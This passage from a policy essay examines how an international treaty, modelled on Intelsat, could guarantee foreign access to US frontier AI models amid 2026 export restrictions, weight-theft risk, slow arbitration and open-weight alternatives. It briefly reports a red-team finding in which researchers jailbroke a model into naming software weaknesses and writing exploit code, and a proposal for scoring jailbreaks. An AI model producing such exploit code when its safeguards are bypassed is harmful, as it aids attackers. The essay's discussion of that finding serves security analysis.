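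*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which organizations could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

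Allied governments asked for a firmer commitment. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use American frontier models despite the ban, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026). The European Union's top digital official then made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request in Washington, but went home without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

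A trusted-partner scheme would also be much less open than Intelsat. Partners would have access only because the United States had chosen them, and it could choose to withdraw that access.

Reiners considers European fears of an American "kill switch" overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a security report, and points out that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies than shutting off its most profitable companies. This is a fair reason to think deliberate blackmail is less likely. But a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 still lost it for more than two weeks, and another hasty decision could cut off access again.

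Companies also refuse customers by country. Anthropic bars organizations based in places it doesn't serve, such as China, and has extended the ban to firms elsewhere whose majority owners are in those places. Its updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). On 20 November, OpenAI began requiring approval for outside services that give their users direct access to its models.

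Users can also lose access to computing. New American limits on the use of overseas data centres have helped delay Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). When a company rents computers abroad, a third country's rules can apply to the chips inside them.

### When a refusal is justified

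A frontier model is more dangerous in the wrong hands than a telephone circuit, so any guarantee of access has to allow some refusals. But a government can misuse any grounds for refusal that the guarantee allows.

The June order shows how hard it is to tell a good refusal from a bad one. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company later found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

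Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get elsewhere. Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers but not American criminals, who lost access only because the company had to switch everything off.

A treaty could do better by tying refusals to what a user could do with the model. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

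- how much they add to what people can already do with existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack they help with;
- how much skill and effort an attacker still needs;
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same. A treaty might allow full suspension only above a certain score and require narrower measures below it. A narrower measure was available in this case, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests.

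Neither the developer nor its government is well placed to do the scoring alone, because the developer wants to keep selling the model and the government may have evidence it won't show to foreigners. Independent examiners with security clearance from several members could review the evidence in private, and a suspension could end automatically after, say, two weeks unless they agreed to extend it. The United States would probably resist giving outsiders this power over an American model. Without outside review, the guarantee would protect members only as long as the United States chose to respect it.

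Commercial motives make the problem worse. Anthropic justifies its ownership rule partly by the danger of distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. It also mentions that the excluded firms could compete with companies in the United States and allied countries. Security may be reason enough for the rule, but a project that promised equal access couldn't refuse a customer for being a competitor.

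### Theft and the number of members

A project that gave every member a full copy of the weights would have to protect all of those copies. If thieves had a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing any particular copy, their annual chance of getting at least one would be 9 per cent with nine copies and 26 per cent with thirty. This assumes that the copies are equally well guarded and the risks are independent. Real thieves would look for the weakest member, so one careless government could matter more than the number of copies.

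Members could require each other to meet a security standard before receiving anything sensitive, much as Intelsat required approval for earth stations. An expensive standard would keep poorer countries out, as the cost of an earth station could, and even rich countries might need time to meet it. When Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, they first had to agree on arrangements for secure access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

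Forethought's 2026 design divides the model's weights among nine founders, so a thief would need pieces from six of them. But no founder could run the model alone if the project broke up, so a founder with one piece would be little more independent than a paying customer. Four founders could also stop everyone else from using the model by refusing to unlock it.

Paid use avoids multiplying copies of the model, and for most members it is safer to share than the model itself. But it doesn't prevent distillation, so the project would have to monitor how customers used the model and sometimes cut them off.

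### Models change faster than tribunals can meet

A satellite stayed useful for years, so a country that waited six months for a connection still got much the same service as everyone else. AI models go out of date faster. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September. Mythos 5.1 already existed by then, but ENISA didn't have it. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't have it either, according to an insider cited by Techzine, although the institute had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

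A guarantee that named a particular model would soon be worth little. A useful guarantee would have to promise each member the newest version available to any comparable customer, with a maximum delay. The exception for dangerous models complicates this, because developers understand the dangers of new models least. A short delay for testing is reasonable, but if developers released a new version every three months and foreign members always waited three months, those members would never have the current one.

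Intelsat's arbitration would also have been too slow to deal with the order of 12 June. Its timetable allowed about a hundred days to form a tribunal, so the tribunal might have first met around 20 September. By then the order had already ended, in June, and Anthropic had a newer model.

An AI treaty would need arbitrators on standby who could order temporary access within days. It should also provide some compensation for lost service, which Intelsat's rules excluded. If a country paid $10 million in advance for a 30-day month and lost access for 18 days, an automatic refund would return $6 million. The refund wouldn't cover the country's lost work, but it would give the seller a financial reason to object to a shutdown.

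### Whoever hosts the machines can switch them off

The country where a data centre stands can cut its power or send in the police, whatever a treaty requires. To address this, Forethought's design spreads data centres among the founding countries and gives those countries' leaders shut-off switches.

Spreading out the machines would work well for computing. In the invented pool, suppose the largest member hosted half of the machines, then left and took them with it. The others would have 50 million hours a month. The remaining members held 60 per cent of the original shares, so the mid-sized country would own one-thirtieth of the smaller pool. It would get about 1.7 million hours a month instead of 2 million. If all the machines had been in the largest member's territory, the mid-sized country would have got none.

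The shut-off switches address a different danger, that the United States might seize the project and use the AI alone. They can't keep a service running. If any founder could use them without the others' consent, nine governments could interrupt everyone's access, instead of only the host.

Machines outside the United States would still contain American-designed chips. Installed chips might keep working after a dispute, but members would need licences to replace or add to them. A pool could keep spare chips in several countries, as Intelsat kept spare satellites in orbit, but these would protect members for a few years at most because chips become outdated.

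### Open-weight models as a substitute

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later take the model away. Anyone who downloads a copy can keep using it after a sanctions order, a bankruptcy or a change of policy. No treaty body is needed to allocate access or hear complaints about it.

Reiners expects Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi to tempt European users for this reason. He describes them as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. That overstates their performance on the hardest tasks, where the best open-weight models are some months behind. For translating documents or answering questions about tax forms, an older model may be good enough, and a government that has tested it knows it won't suddenly change.

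But a copy of the weights still needs computers to run on. A country without its own data centre would have to rent one, and could lose access to it. For such a country, open weights work best together with a guaranteed share of a computing pool. Intelsat's rules also fit this kind of guarantee best.

Future versions are uncertain too, because a developer can stop publishing its weights at any time. The supply also depends partly on the American technology that users want to avoid. The News International blames the delays at Chinese companies on OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter measures against distillation and on the limits on chips. If those restrictions work, the free alternatives will fall further behind just when guaranteed access to American models is hardest to get.

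Nobody can recall open weights if they turn out to be dangerous. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't block them or send everyone a new filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, this is a strong reason not to publish its weights. Open weights can therefore replace a guarantee of access for ordinary models, but probably not for the most powerful ones, which are the ones a joint project would be created to build.

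A cautious government could run an open-weight model on computers it controls for services that must not stop, and pay for a frontier model where it can tolerate an interruption. It would need to test switching between them before an emergency, because software built around one model often works badly with another.
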